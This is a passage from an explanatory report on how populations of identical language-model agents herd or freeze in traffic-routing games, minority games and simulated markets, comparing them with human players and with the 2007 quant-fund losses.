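An agent that believes the warning expects others to move to the quieter road, so it avoids that road. The other agents reason the same way, so hardly anyone moves and the road stays almost empty. The next day's broadcast recommends the same road again and repeats the warning.

Suppose the split is 47 to 3. The crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road, where the trip would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. The split is far from a Nash equilibrium, since any of the 47 could save almost 69 minutes by switching. Yet when Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs with the warning to day 100, none of the populations escaped.

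In similar runs with 20 agents, those who had a slow trip switched roads the next day only 3% of the time, while the few who had a fast trip on the quieter road always returned to the crowded one.

The agents gave a one-sentence reason for each choice. In one run with the warning, 89% of these reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the explanation above, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. The instruction to think about other drivers may also have strengthened the warning's effect.

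### Equal costs from swings and constant crowding

If a share p of the commuters takes one of the roads, the average trip that day takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1−p)(20 + 80(1−p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

Averaged over many days, the squared term splits into two parts, as it did for attendance at the bar:

average time = 60 + 160 × [(average p − ½)² + Var(p)]

With no broadcast, the share on a given road alternates between about 4% and 96%. Its average is one half, so constant crowding adds nothing and the swings add about 160 × 0.46² = 34 minutes. With the warning, one road carries about 96% every day, so the variance is close to zero and constant crowding adds the same 34 minutes. Average travel time alone therefore can't distinguish these two failures.

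Ezaki and colleagues apply the same formula to the share of agents who choose the previous day's quieter road. The formula still works because this share is always either p or 1−p. The share measures how strongly the population responds to the last imbalance. Both populations are steady by this measure, but one responds far too much and the other hardly at all.

When the broadcast gave numbers, the agents as a group responded somewhat too strongly, which added about 6 minutes, and day-to-day variation in their response added another 5. With the tip, the same two effects added 0.4 and about 4 minutes. Variation would have added only 0.8 minutes if the agents had chosen independently, so their choices were still correlated even with the tip, the best of the four broadcasts. The gap between 4 and 0.8 minutes corresponds to an average pairwise correlation of about 0.09 in whether agents took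 the tip.

### Changing the message or its audience

In some new runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning in the broadcast with numbers on day 31. At least 96% of the agents then chose the road that had been almost empty. This moved the jam there, and the average trip that day took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips on days 36 to 50 averaged 67 to 74 minutes, about the same as in populations that had received numbers from the start.

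The opposite change took effect even faster. On the first day of the warning, no agent in any of the five runs took the recommended road. The agents therefore responded mainly to the current message, and a population could leave the crowded road once the message changed.

Warning only some agents can be better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents received numbers, the average times were:

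| Agents warned | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time (minutes) | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

About 69.5% of agents who receive numbers choose the quieter road, compared with 3.8% of those who receive the warning. If a fraction x receives the warning and neither group changes its behaviour, the two groups balance the roads when

0.695(1−x) + 0.038x = 0.5

which gives x ≈ 0.30. This predicts roughly where the minimum lies, but predicts a lower travel time there than the agents achieved. With 12 of 50 agents warned, it predicts 60.2 minutes and the result was 63.5. That is about as good as giving everyone the bare tip, which is much simpler. The 30% also depends on how this model responds to these particular messages, so a developer would have to measure it again for another model.

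Navigation apps can also work best when only some drivers use them. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. The apps reduced carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them. As use grew, traffic converged onto fewer roads. Beyond a level of use that varied by city and app, the reduction in emissions shrank, vanished or reversed.

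### Sensitivity to wording, reasoning and model

Rewording the warning changed its effect. A more emphatic version raised the average trip to 99.8 minutes, so nearly every agent took the same road. One paraphrase led to an average of 95 minutes, like the original. Another, which said that the quieter road might not stay clear, led to 83. Even the report of the previous day's times, which contains no advice, led to averages of 71, 75 or 79 minutes depending on its phrasing.

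Adding information did not reliably help. When Ezaki and colleagues added the travel times to the bare tip, the average rose from 64 to 80 minutes because too many agents now followed the tip. Adding the times to the warning lowered the average from 95 to 86 minutes, but most agents still avoided the quieter road, even though the broadcast showed it had been much faster.

The next table shows the results by model and reasoning setting. A run counts as frozen if the busier road carries at least 75% of agents on average, no more than 20% change roads per day, and the same road stays busier for at least ten days in a row.

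| Model | Tip (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) | Frozen runs with tip | Frozen runs with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
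| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Reasoning made the older GPT model much less likely to avoid the quieter road after a warning. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at medium reasoning, its default setting, avoided that road even without a warning. In one run with the bare tip, which included no warning, 88% of Luna's stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for the older model. Apparently, all the copies of Luna inferred the warning's content on their own. A developer who tested only the older model would have concluded that the bare tip was safe.

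The Claude and Gemini populations also avoided the quieter road more after the warning, but they had already avoided it under the bare tip, so the warning added only 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini. None of them froze, partly because the threshold was set at 20%. In three of the five Claude runs with the warning, between 20.5% and 20.9% of the agents changed roads per day, just above that threshold.

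Differences between individual agents affected the results much less than the message did. The ten original runs with the warning started from different random splits and gave the agents different phrases about how much they minded delays, but their average times ranged only from 92.5 to 95.7 minutes. The average times in the runs with the bare tip ranged from 63.5 to 66.6 minutes. Small changes that reached every agent at once had a large effect, but these populations were not sensitive to their starting point in the way that chaotic learning algorithms are.

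*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to reach a target participation rate. Agents that shared an identifier all made the same choice. Giving agents private random numbers brought the group's losses close to those of independent choice.

Copies of a language model can also settle into a good split. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between roads that took 20 + 3f and 40 + f minutes, where f is the number of agents on the road. On the first day, all 40 took the road that is faster when empty, so the trip took 140 minutes. Within the 20-day simulation they reached the equilibrium, where 15 agents take that road, 25 take the other and every trip lasts 65 minutes. The agents then stayed put because switching would have made their own trips longer. Ezaki and colleagues used different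 roads and prompts, so it isn't clear why the agents settled in this study and not in theirs.

### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 days. Each person could earn a bonus of up to £2 for short travel times. The six groups that received numbers averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that received the tip and warning averaged 61.8. Both results match what 20 people choosing by coin toss would achieve. Given the same messages, groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes.

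People reacted to the warning in different ways, as Selten's commuters did. Of the 119 who answered a questionnaire about it, 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they took the other one because they expected people to switch. Their choices fit these answers. Overall they took the recommended road 51% of the time, but some nearly always took it and others nearly always avoided it, and these habits lasted throughout the session. Almost all the GPT agents, by contrast, avoided the recommended road.

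The comparison isn't exact. The instructions for people didn't ask them to anticipate others' reactions, and the agents had no money at stake.

In a second experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups of 20. Everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many or which ones.

| Agents and people | People taking the recommended road | People's mean time | Agents' mean time | Group's mean time |
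|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 65% | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 83% | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 91% | 44 | 80 | 71 |

The agents avoided the recommended road at least 98% of the time on average, and people learned to take it. In the groups with 15 agents, the share of people on that road rose from 62% in the first few days to 95% in the last ten.

People could only partly make up for the agents' behaviour. If 15 agents take one road, five people help the group most by all taking the other. The agents' trips then last 80 minutes and the people's 40, which gives an average of 70, close to the 71 that these groups achieved. An agent that joined the five people would have cut its own trip from 80 minutes to 44. No agent in the 24 groups averaged less than 60 minutes, while 129 of the 240 people did.

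The people don't seem to have known how many agents there were. On average, they estimated the share of agents at 63%, 67% and 69% when it was 25%, 50% and 75%. They could have learned which road was faster from their own trips alone.

In all eight sets of three groups, traffic was less balanced with 15 agents than with 5. That would be very unlikely by chance if the sets were independent, but some sets shared recruitment periods, and groups that needed more people usually filled first. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that delegating to an agent could leave people worse off in a way that the group's average doesn't show. The experiment measured only travel times in a game, so this remains a hypothesis.

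### Braess's paradox and the form of the history

The record of past rounds in a prompt is also a shared message, and Goodyear and colleagues varied its form. They used two road networks that Amnon Rapoport and colleagues had earlier tested with people. In the first, 18 drivers choose between two routes that each cost 10n + 210, where n is the number of drivers on the route. Each route has one segment that gets congested, which costs 10n, and one that doesn't, which costs 210. At equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and each driver's cost is 300.

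The second network adds a free link between the two routes, so that a driver can use both congestible segments and avoid both fixed ones. Starting from the even split, the first driver to use the link lowers their cost from 300 to 90 + 100 = 190. A congestible segment costs at most 180, even with all 18 drivers on it, while a fixed segment costs 210, so every driver has a reason to take the link. When they all take it, each driver's cost is 180 + 180 = 360, which is higher than the 300 they faced before the link was added. A driver who returned alone to one of the old routes would face a cost of 180 + 210 = 390, so nobody switches back.

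This is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Michailidis and colleagues used a version of it as their small test network, and they write that researchers have observed the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul. In simulations, Bittihn and Schadschneider found that it can still occur when drivers use information like that from modern navigation apps (*Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, 2020).

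The two networks test different abilities. On the first, agents have to split up, while on the second the equilibrium requires them all to do the same thing. Goodyear and colleagues had 18 copies of GPT-4o play each game for 40 rounds with eight versions of the history. Agents saw either the full transcript of earlier rounds, including their own replies, or a short summary. They saw either everyone's choices or only their own. Finally, they saw either their payoff or their regret compared with the best route in that round. The table gives the average number of agents who took the free link:

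| Information in the history | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices and own payoff | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own choices and own payoff | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's choices and own regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own choices and own regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The equilibrium number is 18. People averaged 14.8, and simulated drivers using multiplicative weights averaged 13.9. Changing only the history moved the same model from far below the human average to well above it. Goodyear and colleagues count this as an improvement because play was closer to equilibrium. In this network, however, everyone is worse off at equilibrium than if no one used the link, so better feedback about each agent's own mistakes led the group to a worse outcome.

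On the network without the link, about nine agents took each route on average with every version of the history, but the split varied widely from round to round. The quieter route typically carried only about 15% of the agents when they saw full transcripts and about 40% when they saw summaries, which is roughly what random choice would produce. Agents with full transcripts often seemed to react only to the latest round. Some predicted that other drivers would leave a crowded route, then made the same move. Ezaki's agents made a similar prediction and stayed where they were, but in both cases the copies acted alike and crowded one road.

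In Braess's paradox, extra options do harm even when everyone responds correctly. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) studied a version where some drivers learn about additional roads, for instance from a navigation device. They proved that on some networks, with suitable travel costs, these drivers can end up worse off at equilibrium. Their theorem rules this out for a simple choice between two separate roads. The extra half hour that the warning added for Ezaki's agents therefore has a different cause, since those agents never reached an equilibrium.

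## A stronger model as more players adopt it

Information that gives one driver an advantage can be worth nothing once enough drivers have it. *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2018) gives an example with two roads, where accidents sometimes slow road one. If a share x of drivers takes road one, its travel time is 20 + x on a normal day and 20 + 3x after an accident, while the travel time on road two is always 20 + 2(1−x). The two roads take equally long when 67% of drivers choose road one on a normal day and 40% after an accident, so 27% of all drivers have to change roads after an accident to keep the travel times equal. Drivers who know about accidents save time until they make up more than 27% of all drivers, when enough of them can change roads to give everyone the same travel time.

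The informed drivers lose their advantage in this example, but they never do worse than the others. They are in equilibrium, so they don't all leave road one if some would do better by staying.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a similar decline among traders who pay to learn about an asset's likely return. As more traders do this, the price reflects more of what they know, so uninformed traders can learn more from it. Each informed trader also has fewer uninformed traders to profit from.

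A longer memory in the minority game similarly loses value as more players have it. In simulations from *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game*, by Johnson, Hui and colleagues, players with a six-round memory beat a coin toss only while they made up less than about 55% of the population. Challet, Marsili and Zhang (2000) found in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* that adaptive speculators gained less as more of them competed for the profits from a fixed number of predictable producers.

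An edge can also turn into a loss if everyone who has it acts on it in the same way. Chong and colleagues looked for such a reversal in a minority game played by agents running a stronger language model ("strong agents") and agents running a weaker one ("weak agents"). Players receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the edge is the strong agents' average payoff per round minus the weak agents'.

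### The share at which the edge disappears

Suppose that after a certain history, each weak agent independently chooses left with probability ½ + ε, where ε > 0 measures how predictable the weak agents are. The strong agents predict this lean, and each chooses right with probability q, which measures the stronger model's reliability.

On average, each weak agent gives left a lead of (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε votes, and each strong agent gives right a lead of q − (1−q) = 2q − 1 votes. If strong agents make up a share f of the population, left's average lead per agent is

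D = 2ε(1−f) − (2q−1)f

In a large population, right is the minority side as long as D is positive, so most strong agents win. Setting D to zero gives the threshold share:

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

For ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, this is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If 100 of 1,000 agents are strong, the weak agents give left an average lead of 180 votes and the strong agents reduce it by 60, so right wins comfortably. With 250 strong agents, the two groups cancel out at 150 votes each. With 400, the strong agents' 240 votes outweigh the weak agents' 120, and right becomes the crowded side.

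A more reliable model has a lower threshold f*, because each strong agent offsets more of the crowd's lean. Raising q from 0.8 to 1 lowers f* from 25% to about 17%. A more predictable crowd raises the threshold. With q at 0.8, increasing ε to 0.2 raises f* from 25% to 40%.

### Herding and sharing beyond the threshold

The outcome beyond f* depends on whether the strong agents take one another into account. In Chong and colleagues' herding benchmark, they don't, and each keeps choosing right with probability 0.8. Below f*, strong agents win 80% of the time and earn 0.6 per round, while weak agents win 40% of the time and lose 0.2, so the edge is 0.8. Above f*, left wins instead, so the strong agents lose 0.6, the weak agents gain 0.2 and the edge is −0.8.

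The edge switches abruptly only in a very large population. With 11 agents, chance makes the change more gradual and moves the point where the edge reaches zero from 25% to about 30%. Under herding, agents lose 0.6 each per round if all of them are strong, compared with 0.2 if all are weak. Each agent could therefore have a good reason to adopt the stronger model early on, although everyone would be worse off if all of them did.

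In the sharing benchmark, the strong agents divide themselves between the two sides as well as possible. If half the population is strong, the weak agents on the right make up 20% of the population. Strong agents equal to another 30% can join them before right stops being the minority side, and the remaining 20% have to lose on the left. The strong agents' average payoff is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2, and the weak agents' is −0.2, so the edge is 0.4. In general, the edge beyond the threshold is

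2ε / f

This edge never becomes negative, but as adoption grows, more of it comes from the weak agents' losses. At 90% adoption the edge is 0.22, of which only 0.02 is the strong agents' gain. Greater reliability no longer helps, because the strong agents can already fill the winning side.

No strong agent on the losing side could gain by moving, because its move would put the other side in the majority. But identical agents still need a way to break symmetry and decide which of them should lose.

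### Randomising more as adoption grows

Private randomness can do this if the strong agents use the right amount of it. Let each of them replace its choice with a fair coin toss with probability r. A coin toss favours neither side, so each strong agent's average push to the right falls from 2q − 1 to (1−r)(2q−1). The threshold becomes

f*(r) = 2ε / [2ε + (1−r)(2q−1)]

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, tossing a coin half the time raises the threshold from 25% to 40%. It also reduces the edge below the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 and reduces the loss above it by the same amount. The reversal still happens, because a population with few weak agents can't offset even a small lean that all the strong agents share.

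To keep right in the minority at every level of adoption, the strong agents have to randomise more as their share grows. Their total push, (1−r)(2q−1)f, must stay below the weak agents' total push, 2ε(1−f). This requires r to be greater than

r*(f) = 1 − 2ε(1−f) / [(2q−1)f]

If r is only just above this value, the edge is almost the same as in the sharing benchmark. For ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the figures are:

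| Share of strong agents | Edge with herding | Edge with sharing | Minimum rate of randomising | Strong agents' payoff just above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.80 | +0.80 | 0% | +0.60 |
| 40% | −0.80 | +0.50 | 50% | +0.30 |
| 50% | −0.80 | +0.40 | 67% | +0.20 |
| 75% | −0.80 | +0.27 | 89% | +0.07 |
| 90% | −0.80 | +0.22 | 96% | +0.02 |

At 90% adoption, the strong agents avoid a loss only by ignoring their model's judgement in 96% of rounds.

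The strong agents also have an incentive to randomise less than this. As long as right keeps winning, a single strong agent that stops tossing coins earns 0.6 per round. If many do so, right becomes crowded again, so the arrangement needs someone to enforce it, such as a company that runs all the strong agents. If each strong agent pursued its own payoff, they would randomise less until neither side was a better choice. Their edge would then be about zero, as it is for the informed drivers beyond their threshold.

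Randomness can also help by giving players different experiences. In *Enhanced Winning in a Competing Population by Random Participation*, Yip, Lo and colleagues studied minority-game players who join randomly chosen rounds and score their strategies only in those rounds. In the crowded phase, these players kept an advantage even when they made up 60% of the population.

### Eleven agents and two Gemini models

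Chong and colleagues tested the two benchmarks in a pilot with 11 agents. The strong agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort, and the weak ones on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which costs one-eighth as much, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 1/8th the cost of Pro*. Each prompt included the number of players, the winning sides of the last three rounds, the agent's own choices and payoffs in those rounds, and its total score. It did not include which models the other agents used. The agent wrote up to three sentences of reasoning and then chose a side. Runs lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis covers the last 50.

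The next table compares the measured edge with exact calculations for 11 agents. The last column assumes that the strong agents share a rule that is independent of what the weak agents do.

| Strong agents | Measured edge | Herding | Sharing | Shared rule that ignores the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
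| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

The results fit herding much better than sharing. Even the lone strong agent lost an average of 0.13 per round, but each player would lose 0.25 if all 11 tossed coins. Six strong agents lost 0.46 each, so they would have done better by tossing coins.

To calculate the predicted threshold, Chong and colleagues measured how consistently each type of agent favoured one side after a given history. They estimated ε = 0.039 from a population of weak agents and q = 0.737 from a lone strong agent among weak ones, which gives f* = 0.14. The measured edge fell to 0.05, their cutoff for a negligible edge, at a share of 0.13. The prediction's 95% range runs from 0.07 to 0.25, which weakens this agreement. With a cutoff of zero, the measured threshold is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for herding in a population of 11.

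The only mixed population with a clear reversal had six strong agents out of 11. Six is a majority, so they lose whenever they all choose the same side. Strong agents are also predicted to crowd themselves out while they are still a minority, which is more surprising, but the pilot barely tests this. It included no populations with four or five strong agents, and with three, the predicted edge under herding is only −0.06, too small to detect with so few runs.

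### Volatility when every agent is strong

With 11 strong agents, the average pairwise correlation was 0.16 and the volatility 2.59. These figures are consistent, since the variance identity gives

σ²/N = 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.16 = 2.60

The volatility is therefore not separate evidence of herding. Each strong agent won about 30% of rounds in this population, while each agent in the all-weak population won 37%. The maximum possible average is 45%.

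Herding would produce more correlation than this. For a given history, two strong agents choose independently but favour the same side, each with an average vote of size 2q − 1. If histories favour each side equally often, the overall correlation between the two agents' votes is (2q − 1)², or about 0.22 for q = 0.737, which would produce a volatility of 3.25. This benchmark doesn't allow for the agents' behaviour changing when they played only against copies, which it may have done.

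Ordinary minority-game players, who use random strategy tables, would probably have done better. With eleven players and a three-round memory, α is 8/11, or about 0.73, and at that value such players usually coordinate better than coin-tossers. A larger population of strong agents could do far worse. If the correlation stayed at 0.16 with 101 agents, the volatility would be 17.

The weak agents were also copies of one model, but their choices were almost uncorrelated. Copies of one model therefore don't always make correlated choices. In the all-weak population, volatility was 1.00, which means the agents coordinated about as well as independent coin-tossers. The stronger model's copies were more predictable and did worse in this game.

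### Whether the strong agents read the crowd

The strong agents could have produced the reversal without understanding the crowd. Suppose each of them follows the same fixed rule with probability q, and the rule opposes the weak agents' lean after only half the histories. While strong agents are rare, their wins and losses cancel out, so in a large population their average payoff is zero. Once they are numerous enough, the side their rule favours becomes the majority, and each strong agent loses an average of 2q − 1 per round.

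Chong and colleagues calculated the effect of such a rule but didn't run it with language models. With six strong agents, the rule gives an edge of −0.28, almost the same as herding's −0.30, and the same correlation between strong agents. The estimate of q can't distinguish the rule from herding because it measures how consistent the strong agent is, not whether it chooses against the crowd.

The case with one strong agent best separates the two explanations. The measured edge is +0.11 with a standard error of 0.13, which is compatible with both the +0.10 expected under herding and the +0.01 expected from a rule that ignores the crowd. A more direct measure is how often the strong agents chose against the weak agents' lean, which was 54% of the time (95% interval 51% to 58%). The expected rate is 60% under herding and 50% for a rule that ignores the crowd, so the stronger model may have had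 a slight ability to predict the crowd.

A weaker model with equally consistent habits might lose just as much when many players use it. Chong and colleagues suggest testing this by giving a mid-tier model the same share of the population.

The evidence is also limited because the pilot used one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs for each setting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks as of February 2026, but Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page now ranks it 42nd of 248 models. Newer models, or the same model with more reasoning, may herd to a different degree.

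### A private random number in the prompt

In another set of runs, every agent's prompt included a private random number between 0 and 1, which it could use in any way or ignore. The results were:

| Strong agents | Correlation without the number | Correlation with it | Edge without the number | Edge with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
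| 3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

The correlation between strong agents fell sharply in two of the three populations where it could be measured, but the strong agents didn't regain their advantage, and the lone strong agent lost the advantage it had. With six strong agents the loss was smaller, but that result comes from a single run.

Randomising at a fixed rate would shrink both the edge and the loss, as happened here, but it seems to explain only part of the change. The simplest way to randomise with the number is to choose side A if it is below one half. The strong agents' choices matched this rule in 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, which would mean they used the number as a coin about a sixth of the time. They would have had to do so about a third of the time to account for the drop in their estimated reliability from 0.737 to 0.652.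 The number may therefore have changed their reasoning in some other way as well.

The weak agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations, but their choices matched the simple rule only 52% of the time. Even so, their volatility fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when they played among themselves. Since both groups received the number, the experiment can't show what would happen if only the strong agents had it.

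Foster's models used random numbers well when the prompt stated the probabilities, but here the agents had to choose them without knowing how many others ran the same model. Six strong agents out of 11 would have to toss a coin about 86% of the time, according to the formula with the pilot's estimates. Chong and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead randomise more after recent losses, but they haven't tested this.

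### Adoption in other games and markets

Wider adoption can also help a model's users in some games. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats each AI provider as a single player that instructs all its clients and tries to maximise their total payoff. The paper proves that in a single round, treating providers as the players changes the equilibrium outcomes only if some provider advises more than one participant in the same interaction.

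In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players lose 2 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the other loses nothing. A provider with 90% of the clients tells them to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. The provider with the other 10% tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients lose 2.3 on average, and the small provider's lose 0.4. In a game that rewards choosing the same action as the majority, the larger provider's clients do better.

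A medium-sized provider can do best. In another example, ten players each pick a number, and a prize of 100 goes to groups of exactly four who pick the same number. With three providers advising five, four and one of the players, there is an equilibrium in which their clients average about 10, 12.25 and 0. The provider with five clients can form a winning group of four but has one client left over.

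*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) puts a limit on the harm that can follow in matching markets such as hiring when employers each prefer an accurate shared algorithm to private advice. The best possible total welfare is at most twice what the employers achieve by choosing for themselves. This limit applies to equilibria and some more general outcomes of that market. Herding agents in a large minority game are far from equilibrium, because any one of them could gain by switching sides.

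The same product can also have a threshold in one place and none in another. In Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations of heavy traffic, Google Maps kept reducing emissions in Milan up to full adoption. In Rome, the reduction was largest at 40% adoption, and at higher adoption emissions rose to as much as 2.2% above their level without the service.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested a strategy of buying stocks whose news headlines GPT-4 rated as positive and selling stocks whose headlines it rated as negative. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang regard this as suggestive evidence that the strategy became less profitable as more investors used language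 models and prices reflected news faster. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so its spread can explain little of the fall from 6.54 to 3.68, which is more than half of the total decline.

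## Trading with similar models

When most traders want to buy a share, they push its price up, so buyers pay more and the few sellers do well. To that extent, a market is a minority game. But buyers have to sell later, and they profit if other people keep buying in the meantime.

Suppose a share costs $100, and its price rises by $1 for every ten shares that people buy and falls by $1 for every ten they sell. Ten people buy one share each at $101, ten more buy at $102 the next day, and another ten at $103 the day after. If the three groups then sell in the same order, a day apart, the first gets $102 and makes $1 per share, the second gets $101 and loses $1, and the third gets $100 and loses $3. If all 30 people sell on the same day, the price drops to $100 and even the first group loses $1 per share. Following a trend therefore makes money only for those who buy early and sell before the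 others.

Traders who know what an asset is really worth also crowd one another out. They buy whenever the price is too low, which closes the gap they profit from. But this also makes the price more accurate, which helps everyone who relies on it. In the El Farol bar problem, agreement has no such benefit and only causes crowding or empty seats.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

During the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose stocks suffered record losses. These funds held long positions, which gain when a stock rises, and equally large short positions, which gain when a stock falls. Movements of the whole market should therefore have had little effect on them.

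Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind on US stock prices. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. This resembles a minority-game strategy because it bets against the previous day's crowd and profits if price moves reverse.

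Before trading costs, the strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, while the money in funds of this type grew rapidly. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to this competition and partly to calmer markets and better trading technology. Funds could make up for lower returns with leverage, borrowing money to hold larger positions. To earn the 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have needed positions about 4.5 times as large for the same capital.

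The strategy's simulated returns without extra leverage show how unusual that week was:

| Day in August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 stock index |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations if daily returns are independent. With positions 4.5 times as large, the loss would have been about 31%. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the most successful funds.

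Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. As it sold its long positions and bought back its short ones, it moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds lost money and reduced their own positions, which moved prices further. Diversifying across hundreds of stocks gave each fund little protection because other funds held the same ones.

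Friday's rebound supports this explanation, since prices would have had little reason to recover if the strategy had stopped working. An investor who followed the strategy all week without extra leverage would have lost only 0.43%. Funds that had cut their positions by Thursday missed part of the recovery.

In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and concluded that the selling had probably begun in July. They also found signs that market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, began pulling back on 8 August, which left fewer people to trade with. They call their explanation speculative because all the evidence is indirect.

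### The risk that more agents cannot remove

Lo also co-wrote *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model traders that splits each agent's trade into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between an asset's true value and its price, so it pushes the price towards that value. The residual is everything else, such as a response to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion.

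If each agent's residual has variance σ² and the average pairwise correlation is ρ, the variance identity gives the variance of the average residual among N agents as

(1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as agents join, but the second doesn't depend on N. With ρ = 0.1, the average of ten agents has 19% of a single agent's variance, while the average of a thousand still has 10%. Ross and colleagues call the second term a risk floor.

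To estimate it, they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between value and price, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five replies per model and scenario, then removed the part of each model's trades that the gap could explain. The variance of the remaining trades was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models. Averaging eight such models would reduce the variance to 0.0114, compared with 0.0026 if they were independent.

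The correlation was higher between more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the reply they prefer. A regression on two variables, the pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company, explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs using MMLU-Pro and 47% using Chatbot Arena ratings. Coming from the same company made no detectable difference.

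This evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model belongs to six of them, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. A standard test that treats all 21 pairs as independent gives the reported p-value of 0.001 for the Chatbot Arena ratings. The two measures also rank some models very differently. Among the eight models that Ross and colleagues list (they write that they tested seven), GPT-5.4 nano ranks second from the bottom on MMLU-Pro but third from the top on Chatbot Arena.

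The finding about companies is even less certain. The list contains two models from each of four companies. If the seven models came from it, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, which is too few to conclude that using several providers wouldn't help.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that correlated residuals don't necessarily reflect a shared mistake either. Two models that both buy a little more when analysts are optimistic will have correlated residuals even if buying more is sensible. Averaging five replies also removes some of the randomness that would separate individual copies, so single agents may be less alike than the estimate suggests.

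### Accurate and false information

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside agents that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The models received a noisy estimate of this value. In separate runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models grew.

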